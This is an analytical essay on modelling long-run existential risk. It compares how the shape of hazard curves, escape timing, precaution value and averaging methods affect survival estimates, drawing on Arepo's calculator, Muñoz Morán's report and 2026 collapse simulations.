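Arepo's results suggest a rough estimate of the harm from delay. Moving the present back by ten progress years caused a loss 1.9% as large as the loss from extinction. If a delay to AI held back all other technology by ten years too, it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction from AI by at least about two percentage points. For someone who thinks that chance is 20%, the delay would need to remove only about a tenth of the risk, but someone who thinks it is 1% would conclude that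 the delay could not be worthwhile. A delay that affected only AI would do less harm, unless AI would have helped to make humanity safe in other ways.

The reason for a change of pace also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that choose between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence closer, but the effect on the chance of doom changes direction at a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. So the exponent ζ may depend on how many firms compete and what they stand to gain, rather than being a fixed property of the technology.

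### When progress years and calendar years diverge

Arepo's rule of thumb counts each calendar year as one progress year. The rule fails if progress speeds up. Progress has already sped up in parts of AI, where Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it compared. If AI also speeds up research in other fields, a calendar year could contain more than one progress year.

Under the default curves, escape becomes more likely than harm in progress year 101. If all technology advanced twice as fast from 2026 onwards, that point would arrive around 2040 instead of 2054. But the AI measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics. A self-sustaining settlement also needs factories, test flights and years of experience with life support, which faster software speeds up less. An acceleration confined to AI would be unbalanced, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument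 for faster progress would not apply to it. To represent it in the calculator, a user would have to compress only the curves that depend on AI.

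## How much does the shape of the curve change the answer?

If a civilisation escapes in a known year, its chance of surviving until then depends only on the cumulative hazard up to that year, whatever the shape of the harm curve. The shape matters when the year of escape is uncertain or changes, and when estimating the value of a precaution in a particular decade. It matters most when a modeller extends the curve centuries beyond the period covered by any forecast.

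### Four curves with the same area

Suppose that four modellers agree that the cumulative hazard of harm will reach 0.5 by year 200, but draw different curves:

- Constant: 0.25% a year throughout.
- Straight rise: from zero to 0.5% a year in year 200.
- Logistic: a ceiling of 0.5% a year, a midpoint in year 100 and a steepness of 0.05.
- Jump: zero until year 100, then 0.5% a year.

The areas under the constant, straight and jumping curves are simple rectangles and triangles. For a logistic curve with ceiling a, steepness k and midpoint m, the cumulative hazard up to year t is

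H(t) = (a/k) × ln[(1 + e^(k(t − m))) / (1 + e^(−km))]

Here a/k is 0.1, so H is 0.069 in year 100 and 0.5 in year 200. The table gives the chance of surviving until escape for different escape dates. After year 200, all three rising curves stay at about 0.5% a year.

| Year of escape | Constant | Straight rise | Logistic | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 78% | 88% | 93% | 100% |
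| 150 | 69% | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| 200 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 300 | 47% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

If escape is fixed in year 200, all four modellers get the same chance of survival, because it depends only on the total danger, not on when the danger comes. If escape comes in year 100, their answers range from 78% to 100%. If it comes after year 200, the order reverses and the constant curve becomes the safest.

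The shape of the curve also affects how much an earlier escape helps. Moving the escape from year 200 to year 150 adds 8 percentage points under the constant curve and 17 under the jump. The gain is larger under the jump because the last 50 years are the most dangerous when the curve rises.

When the date of escape is uncertain, the chance of survival under each curve is an average over the possible dates. If escape is equally likely to come in year 100 or year 300, that chance is about 63% for both the constant curve and the straight rise, 65% for the logistic curve and 68% for the jump. If escape instead has a constant 1% chance of coming each year from the start, survival is 80% likely for the constant curve, 85% for the straight rise, 87% for the logistic curve and 88% for the jump. In that case, the choice between a constant and a rising hazard matters more than the choice among the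 rising ones, so a modeller may not need to decide between a straight line and an S-curve for harm.

### Why changing the sharpness is not a fair test

In Arepo's calculator, the sharpness setting A controls the curve's shape but also shifts its timing, so changing A and rerunning the program doesn't test shape alone. A hazard reaches half its ceiling when u^A e^u equals 1, where u is the time since the start of the curve divided by its scale C. For the default extinction curve, with A at 6, this happens at u = 0.87, or about progress year 108. With A at 1 and everything else unchanged, it happens at u = 0.57, or about year 76. This change makes the hazard in year 71 about fifteen times as high, at 0.025% a year instead of 0.0017%.

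The cumulative hazard of extinction from 2024 to 2100 also rises, from 2.0% to 2.7%, if technology advances by one progress year per calendar year. The whole increase comes from the curve's earlier midpoint, not its more gradual shape. If we also lengthen the scale from 108 to 165, which moves the midpoint back to year 108, the cumulative hazard returns to 2.0%. The two curves still differ from year to year, and the hazard in year 71 remains ten times the default, but the differences cancel by 2100 because the period happens to be centred on the midpoint.

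A fair test therefore has to hold either the midpoint or the area fixed. Arepo's published variations on the pessimistic inputs set curves to zero, compress them or move the present to a different progress year. They all keep the default sharpness, so they do not test shape.

Running time made broader tests difficult. On Arepo's 2019 laptop, an early version took 153 seconds with 1,000 progress years and 30 civilisations, and Arepo thought running time grew with the square of the number of progress years. At that rate, a run with 3,000 progress years and 10 civilisations would take nearly eight minutes, and a thousand runs with random inputs would take more than five days. Arepo considered such a simulation effectively impossible for most users.

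#### Testing the escape curve

This small test uses the earlier race between harm and escape, without setbacks or background risk, because it is quick to run. The escape curve is the best one to vary, since most paths are still in the perils during its slow early decades. The table compares the default curve with four alternatives. Two have the same midpoint as the default, and the other two have the same cumulative hazard up to year 171, which is a century of progress after the calculator's present.

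| Escape curve | Half of ceiling | Escaped by year 101 | By year 151 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (A = 1.5, C = 240) | year 226 | 4% | 32% | 69% |
| Same midpoint, A = 1 | year 226 | 11% | 48% | 75% |
| Same midpoint, A = 3 | year 226 | 0.2% | 9% | 60% |
| Same area, A = 1 | year 306 | 7% | 36% | 69% |
| Same area, A = 3 | year 179 | 1% | 25% | 69% |

When the area under the curve is fixed, all three curves give a 69% chance of escape, even though one rises almost in a straight line and another barely moves for 30 years. When the midpoint is fixed at year 226 instead, varying the sharpness changes the chance of escape by 15 percentage points. But this comparison also changes the amount of escape hazard, because a sharper curve is lower throughout the years before the midpoint, and most paths end well before then.

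That agreement depends partly on the period over which we match the areas. In the default race, 71% of paths have ended by year 171, so the match covers most of the period that matters. Matching over a much shorter or longer period would leave larger differences.

The agreement would probably not hold in the full calculator either. Setbacks there tend to keep technology in the high eighties, where the matched curves differ most. In progress year 91, the curve with A = 1 gives a 0.35% chance of escape per year, while the curve with A = 3 gives 0.03%. A civilisation kept near that level by setbacks would have a far lower chance of escape with the sharper curve.

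### What shape means for precautions

A precaution that lasts only a few years removes part of the hazard in those years, so its value depends on how high the curve is at the time. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, gives a formula that works for any sequence of yearly risks. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the risks of extinction in successive years, and v₁, v₂ and so on the value of each year that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is then

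(1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

The value of a precaution is the difference between this sum with it and without it. In one worked example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which gives a 20% chance of extinction, and 0.01% a year after that. The example assumes that the universe lasts 10,000 years and that every year has equal value. Halving the risk for the first five years then adds about 28.6 years of value. This roughly matches the expected future of about 5,100 years multiplied by 0.56%, which is about how much the precaution raises the chance of reaching each year after the first few.

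If the annual risk instead rises in a straight line from zero to 0.446% over the century, the area under the curve is the same as in the flat case, and humanity still has an 80% chance of surviving the century. But halving the risk in the first five years is then worth about 1.4 years of value, one twentieth of what it is worth under the flat curve. Halving it in the last five years is worth about 55 years. Two people who agree on the chance of surviving the perils can therefore disagree about whether to spend money on protection now or later.

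This comparison covers only precautions that wear off. A vaccine stockpile might expire within a decade, while research done early could reduce the risk for the whole century. Rethink Priorities calls how long an effect lasts its "persistence" and gives examples of 1, 5, 50, 500 and 2,000 years. A permanent halving of risk would be worth almost the same under both curves, because the area under each curve is the same and the halving removes half of it. The abridged report finds that very large values need fairly high persistence, which may be implausible.

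### Comparing whole risk profiles

Muñoz Morán also compared four broad patterns of risk: constant risk, one time of perils, two times of perils with a safer era after each, and an exponential fall towards a floor. The second and third are versions of what Muñoz Morán calls the Great Filters Hypothesis, in which humanity faces one or more dangerous eras and risk is otherwise low. Combining these patterns with five ways the value of each year could grow gives 20 scenarios.

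Under the default settings, the expected value of the future ranges from thousands of times this year's value, in scenarios such as constant risk with steadily growing value, to billions of times, in scenarios such as two filters with logistic growth in value. Because these two scenarios differ in both risk and value, the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the risk curve alone.

The two factors multiply each other's effects. If the yearly risk is a small constant r, the expected value is roughly 1/r when every year is worth the same, 1/r² when value grows in proportion to time, and 6/r⁴ when it grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in all directions. Cutting r to a tenth multiplies the expected value by 10, 100 or 10,000 in these three cases. A small disagreement about the risk that remains after the time of perils can therefore affect the answer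 more than all disagreements about the time of perils combined.

The total is finite in all 20 scenarios because the risk stays above zero forever. Muñoz Morán's proof does not cover risk that falls exponentially to zero or value that grows exponentially without a cap, so the finding that reducing risk has finite value depends partly on which profiles the report includes.

#### How likely is each profile?

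Comparing profiles does not settle how much weight each deserves. Bernard lists several futures that do not fit a single time of perils followed by lasting safety. Humanity might get through one dangerous period with the help of AI and then fail to get through another. AI might make people richer without making them safer, or technology might keep creating new risks faster than people can manage them.

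Bernard does not assign a probability to any of the 18 premises behind the strong version of the view. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be 1.8%. Bernard warns that some premises may not be necessary, and they are probably not independent, so these figures show only how quickly the probability can shrink. Bernard thinks anyone who bases the case for reducing risk on this version alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%.

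A plausible mechanism can sometimes suggest a shape. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* imagines that humanity dies out if even one person wants to destroy everything. If each person has a one-in-a-trillion chance a year of wanting this and being able to do it, the yearly risk is about 0.8% with 8 billion people, 8% with 80 billion and 55% with 800 billion. With exponential population growth, the risk follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. But the commenter also suggests that richer and wiser people will spend more on staying alive, which would push the risk down, and has no firm view on which effect would be stronger in the long run.

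### Three structures for the next thousand years

Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) studied the effect of such choices directly, by asking how likely civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The abstract describes the question as "deliberately ill-posed", because the assumed shape of the hazard determines the answer more than the evidence does. It reports results for three structures:

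- a time of perils, with high risk followed by low risk
- a Markov chain in continuous time, in which several dangers compete
- a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop

Sepulveda-Jimenez started with a range of plausible values for each rate and allowed the rates to rise and fall together. The natural risk, the only rate that evidence closely constrains, came from the bound by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Sepulveda-Jimenez then adjusted the ranges to fit forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and experienced forecasters debated such risks.

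The median chance of collapse ranges from about 1% to about 49% across the models, or about 0.001% to 0.067% a year if spread evenly over the 1,000 years. The range of medians is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and almost all of it comes from the choice of model structure. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-run risk reflects the modeller's assumptions and should not count as a measurement.

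Some of this spread, however, reflects disagreement about how dangerous the world is, which would remain even if everyone used the same type of curve. The 1% figure comes from a version labelled "post-alignment", which appears to describe a world that has already made advanced AI safe, while the 49% figure comes from the causal model. The areas under the curves must also differ, because equal areas would give the same answer.

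A simpler calculation shows why forecasts to 2100 cannot settle the matter. Leaving out forecasts of exactly zero, the median forecast in the tournament corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.029% a year from 2023 to 2100, or a cumulative hazard of 0.022. Here are three ways to continue from there:

| Curve with a cumulative hazard of 0.022 by 2100 | Chance of extinction within 1,000 years |
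|---|---|
| Constant until 2100, then zero | 2% |
| Constant throughout | 25% |
| Straight rise from zero, continuing at the same slope | 98% |

All three match the forecast exactly. An S-curve that fits it could end almost anywhere between the second and third rows, because forecasters cannot infer the ceiling from data early in the climb. They could narrow the range only by giving separate estimates for later centuries, for which they would have much less evidence.

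Another simulation of the next 1,000 years, by Blanco and colleagues (2026), supports the same conclusion. It followed ten possible futures. Hazards such as asteroid strikes were the same in all ten, but factors such as the rate of resource depletion differed (Universe Today, *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*). Technology grew without interruption in the futures named Golden Age and Out of Eden, while civilisation collapsed early and often in Big Brother and Sword of Damocles. Across the ten, civilisation was technologically active for between 38% and 100% of its lifespan. The simulation offers evidence about what helps a civilisation last, but it does not estimate the probability of any of the ten futures.

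### Do these models only restate their assumptions?

A sceptic could say that all such models turn guesses into other guesses. The calculator's inputs are guesses, and having so many of them can make a guess look like a calculation. The study by Sepulveda-Jimenez offers some support for this objection. One of its parameters describes how forecasts of extinction relate to the broader event of unrecoverable collapse. Fitting the model to the forecasts barely changed that parameter, so the result was almost the same as its starting value.

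Arepo's results also vary widely depending on who supplies the numbers. Six people, including Arepo and Grilo, entered their own probabilities into a simpler calculator without curves, three of them off the cuff. Solving the Markov chain for each person gives chances of becoming interstellar of 17%, 41%, 42%, 52%, 66% and 98%. Switching between a sharp and a gradual escape curve changes the result much less.

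These six entries illustrate Arepo's reply to Grilo that explicit inputs give people something specific to argue about. The person behind the 17% gave a multiplanetary civilisation an 88% chance of falling back into a time of perils and only a 3% chance of becoming interstellar directly. If we lower the first figure to 10% and add the difference to the second, the overall chance rises from 17% to 47%. Grilo, whose entry produced the 98%, put the chance of a fall to industrial or preindustrial technology at zero. If these two people had compared only their final figures, they would not have known to discuss relapses and collapses.

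Written assumptions are also easier to check. In the comments on the 2025 essay, Arepo assumed a 1–2% chance per year of a catastrophe short of extinction, and put the risk over 10 to 20 years at 20–35%. Compounding the yearly chances gives 10–33%, so the lower end was too high. Readers can find this error because Arepo wrote down the numbers. Similarly, the default rule for the size of setbacks could be tested against the period since 1945, which it fit badly, whereas a belief that setbacks are "fairly common" would have been too vague to test.

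A model can also reveal consequences that its author did not deliberately put in. Removing the extinction curve barely changes the result, and three very different escape curves all give 69%. These results follow from the assumptions, but few people could have intuited them from the list of default parameters.

The reply does not justify trusting the final percentage. People can debate only the inputs a model contains, and a detailed model can distract them from what it omits. Arepo later listed ten considerations for comparing AI catastrophes with other kinds, including whether success with AI would be permanent and how a collapse would change people's values. The earlier model barely covered any except the first three, which are the yearly risk of other catastrophes, the difficulty of recovering and the difficulty of flourishing afterwards.

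Inputs may also depend on one another. A reader suggested that having fewer resources might lower a society's yearly risk of collapse by making it more careful, or that leftover nuclear weapons might raise the risk. Arepo thinks we can treat the inputs as independent at first and adjust them for each decision. That is reasonable for a rough comparison, but a thousand random runs with independent inputs would give a misleading range if the true values tended to be high or low together.

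### How to report the results

A modeller who gives a single percentage hides most of this. The modeller should ideally run at least three shapes, such as a straight rise, an S-curve and a jump, and match their areas up to a stated date so that any remaining difference is due to shape. A second comparison with different areas would show how much depends on the overall level of danger. The modeller should also report near-term results separately, since the area-matched escape curves above lead to the same eventual outcome but give chances of escape by year 101 ranging from 1% to 7%.

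If readers need one number, a weighted average can supply it. For example, with the midpoint of the escape curve fixed, someone might give the default curve a weight of one half and the more gradual and sharper versions a quarter each. The average chance of escape is then about 68%, within a range of 60% to 75%. Publishing the weights lets readers replace them with their own.

The modeller should average the final probabilities, not the hazards. For example, the long-run risk might be equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in a billion a year. The chance of surviving a million years is practically zero in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so the average is about 50%. Averaging the two hazards first gives about 1 in 20,000 a year, which implies a survival chance of about 10⁻²². For short periods with low risk, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

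The type of average also matters. Leaving out the zeros, the arithmetic mean of the tournament's forecasts of extinction is 0.165% a year, while the geometric mean, which gives less influence to a few very high forecasts, is 0.0136%. Over the 77 years to 2100, these correspond to a 12% and a 1% chance of extinction. In the comments on the calculator, Arepo preferred a geometric mean for very uncertain probabilities. Grilo agreed that it often works better for combining different people's forecasts, but argued that once someone has settled on a distribution over possible probabilities, the best single estimate is its arithmetic mean. Grilo is right about this last point, because the overall chance of an event is the average of its chances under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis.

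The weights should also change as time passes, since survival is evidence for the lower risks. A reader of Muñoz Morán's report gave an example in which every constant risk per century from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. The chance of extinction, given survival until then, is one half in the first century, one third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 1 in 11, compared with about 1 in 1,000 if the risk is known to be one half per century. The average hazard curve falls over time even though the risk in each possible world is constant.
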